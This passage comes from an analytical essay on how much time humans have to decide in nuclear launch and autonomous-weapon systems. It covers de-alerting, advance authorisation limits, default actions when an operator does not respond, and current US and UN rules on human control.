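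For nuclear forces, the equivalent is being able to retaliate after an attack. Chambers and colleagues call a mobile ICBM the most straightforward way to make the American force much more survivable. The Obama administration considered one to lengthen decision time, but chose to replace the missiles in silos. A mobile missile would be expensive and face political resistance. Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option open and, in the meantime, giving priority to communications that would survive an attack.

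*Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010), by a former US arms-control official, distinguishes the risk of deliberate nuclear use from the risk of launching by mistake. Measures that slow a launch reduce the risk of a mistake but may increase the risk of deliberate use. Ford proposes more survivable command systems and better missile defences, which he thinks would reduce the risk of a mistake without weakening deterrence. The case for command systems is stronger, because American submarines can already survive an attack but would then need to receive an order. Missile defence would have to cope with hundreds of Russian missiles, and the American Physical Society's model required thousands of orbiting interceptors to stop ten North Korean ones.

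The president could also change what the forces must be ready to do. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, propose replacing the requirement for a prompt response with guidance that assumes retaliation would begin after days or longer. Some forces would stay on alert to give the president time to confirm an attack. The guidance would cost almost nothing, but it would work only if the forces and their communications could survive that long, and a president under attack could still ignore it.

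### Giving up the fast option

De-alerting means making nuclear weapons physically slower to launch. Brown and Lewis list proposals such as pinning open safety switches in the silos, covering the silos with several metres of soil, and storing warheads away from their missiles. With these measures in place, a false alarm couldn't lead to a launch within minutes, even if the president believed it.

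The main objection to de-alerting is that both sides would hurry to make their weapons ready again in a crisis, and each would have a reason to attack before the other finished. Chambers and colleagues add that crews who don't train for immediate launch would lose proficiency and might make mistakes when their weapons returned to alert. They reject both de-alerting and a policy of never launching quickly, although they consider an agreement with Russia more attractive than acting alone. Russia has shown little interest in one, and it depends more heavily on land-based missiles.

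The fear of a race is most persuasive if every weapon is off alert. If submarines at sea remained ready, destroying the silos early in a crisis wouldn't prevent retaliation, so an attacker would gain much less. There is little experience to settle the matter. The United States and Russia took thousands of warheads off alert in 1991, but Ford notes that most were weapons they no longer wanted.

At the petrol depot, there is no opponent who might exploit the same remedy. If every delivery is smaller than the free space in the tank, nobody has to stop it in time. The depot has to accept smaller deliveries and measure the free space correctly before each one.

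### Deciding in advance

The four ways don't include automation, because Chambers and colleagues were studying a decision that only the president may make. In other systems, a machine can take the last step. Suppose the warship's operator, who has 7 seconds to approve a shot at the faster missile, takes a median of 10 seconds, with a σ of 0.6. He would be late 72 percent of the time, and halving his median would only reduce that to 29 percent. If the ship can't mount its radar higher, the captain may have to decide hours earlier when and where its defences are allowed to fire by themselves.

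The captain then has as long as he needs to think, but he has to judge a situation that hasn't happened yet. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), lists limits a person could set in advance on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

Duration matters because the situation can change after the decision. If harmless aircraft that the machine would mistake for targets enter the area at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, the probability that at least one enters during D hours is

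P = 1 − exp(−λD)

If one such aircraft arrives every 100 hours on average, the probability that at least one arrives is 1 percent during a one-hour authorisation, 21 percent during a day and 81 percent during a week. Landmines are an extreme case because someone chooses the place but sets no time limit. A limit on the number of engagements doesn't prevent the first error, but it makes the system stop until a person has looked at what it hit. However, it may also stop the system in the middle of a real attack.

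Software could check such conditions before each action. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems under machine-readable legal instruments, which software would evaluate as the systems act and which a person could revoke. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions. Such checks also depend on accurate information. If the SA-15 launcher near Tehran had followed strict rules about area and direction, it would have applied them to the wrong part of the sky because it was misaligned by 107 degrees.

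### The default when nobody answers

A person who doesn't answer may be busy, asleep, cut off or still checking. The designer therefore has to decide what the system does in the meantime. The formula for the premium on haste gives a rule. Acting is the better default if the probability that the danger is real exceeds

A / (A + B − C)

where A is the loss from acting needlessly and B − C is the loss that acting in time prevents.

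A nuclear reactor shuts itself down without waiting for an operator. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power failure drops the rods in and stops the chain reaction. Suppose a needless shutdown stops a 1,000-megawatt plant for two days, electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour, and a necessary shutdown prevents $2.4 billion of damage. The needless shutdown loses the owner $2.4 million of electricity sales, so shutting down is the better default whenever the probability of a real fault is above 0.1 percent. A needless shutdown isn't entirely harmless, because the fuel still gives off about 6 percent of its full-power heat immediately afterwards and needs cooling, but operators can normally restart the plant.

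A mistaken nuclear launch cannot be undone. If starting a war by mistake is ten times as bad as losing the missiles by waiting, launching is the better choice only when the probability of attack is above 91 percent. An unanswered call does not make an attack more likely, so the missiles should stay in their silos unless someone orders a launch. The reactor, by contrast, should act unless someone has good reason to stop it.

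The default also determines what happens when an operator responds too late. Suppose a weapon system produces 1,000 alarms, of which 10 are real, and its operator is late for a quarter of them and correct about the rest. The system would make about 248 mistaken launches in veto mode, or leave two or three real attacks unanswered in approval mode. Missing an attack might still be serious enough to justify veto mode on a ship at war, far from civilian traffic, where most alarms are real.

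A commander can reduce the risk of shooting down an airliner by keeping civilian traffic out of the area. Closing the airspace over Tehran on the night of 8 January 2020 would have delayed some airliners by a few hours, but Flight 752 would not have flown near the missile unit that shot it down.

Many systems can also separate protective steps from irreversible ones. A ship's computer could turn the ship, release decoys and start jamming while a person decides whether to shoot. On a nuclear warning, officials could move the president and launch bombers, which can return. However, an opponent may take these steps for preparations to attack. The designer also has to decide who may cancel a protective step. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, and the operators cut them back.

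The Soviet Union prepared for an attack that killed its leaders before they could respond. Its Perimeter system, which Brown and Lewis date to 1985, used missiles carrying radio equipment to send launch orders to any surviving ICBMs. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. The system reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on warning, since they could expect their forces to retaliate even if they waited too long. But it also created a new way for a war to start or continue by mistake.

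### Current rules on human control

Reactor designers have had standard minimum times for operators to respond since the 1970s. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the main declarations on nuclear weapons set no minimum time for human judgement, and the UN has only begun to draft its rules.

The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions, which is the right default for an irreversible action. Senior officials must review most new weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or very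 large attacks, which leave a supervisor the least time. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them. Neither statement sets a minimum time for the decision, so a president could satisfy both by choosing from a computer's list after ten seconds.

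At the UN, the experts' December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for weapons that people can deactivate "in a timely manner", but gave no number of seconds for either. What counts as timely depends on the weapon. If a weapon engages a target every 10 seconds and its supervisor takes a minute to notice a fault and switch the weapon off, it engages six more targets in that minute.

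The experts adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report's definition covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. In a network, the sensor that finds the target and the computer that confirms it may change from one engagement to the next, so it may be impossible to know beforehand which parts make up the weapon. This makes advance authorisation a problem, because a commander can't judge the reliability of components he doesn't know he will be using.

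The final text may be weaker on human control than the draft. The South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 reported in *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control and protection had been dropped. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Turkey stated on record at the United Nations that it doesn't read the references to human judgement as requiring constant direct control of a weapon.

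On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The states put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International reported in *'Killer robots'* (2026). Every state had to agree, so a few could block a stronger mandate.

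A single minimum time would probably be a poor rule. A minimum of thirty seconds would prevent a ship's crew from approving a shot at a fast missile in time, but would be far too short for checking whether a building is still a military base. The drafters could instead require each government to measure how long its operators need, compare this with the time they get, and show how many planted errors the operators catch.

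### Faster automation on both sides

Armed forces have good reasons to automate. Some attacks are too fast for a person to respond to, and a large attack can involve more targets than a crew can handle. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator. Faster software can also give people more time to think. If a computer produces a plan in one minute instead of 19, the commander can spend the other 18 checking it.

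He gets those 18 minutes only if nobody uses them to strike sooner. Suppose two opponents each have 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, and their operators take a median of 20 seconds, with a σ of 0.6. About 3 percent of decisions come too late. The two sides then take turns speeding up their weapons, each time leaving the opponent a fifth less time than they have themselves. After five turns, one side has 25 seconds and the other has 20. More than a third of the first side's decisions and about half of the second's are now late, although the operators are no slower. Both sides have a strong reason to let machines decide, and neither has gained much advantage over the other.

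Each side may see the danger and still speed up, because being slower than the other side is worse. Nuclear forces followed a similar course. By Ford's account, both superpowers generally built them to be usable as quickly as technology allowed. Late in the Cold War, the United States could reportedly launch about 90 percent of its Minuteman missiles within three minutes of an order, and by some estimates the Soviet Union could launch up to 80 percent of its force as quickly.

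The objection applies mainly to weapons that threaten the other side's forces. Automating the choice of targets for long-range strikes gives an opponent less time to decide, because the opponent has to expect an attack sooner. A gun that can only hit missiles about to strike a ship has little effect on that time, however fast it is.

Solving this problem requires both sides to agree to give each other time. In January 1995, Russian warning crews reportedly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile, and President Boris Yeltsin received the case used to authorise a nuclear launch. In 1998, the United States and Russia agreed to share early-warning data and to consider a joint centre for doing so, which might have helped each recognise the other's harmless launches. Brown and Lewis report that the centre never opened and that the Obama administration had little success reviving the idea.
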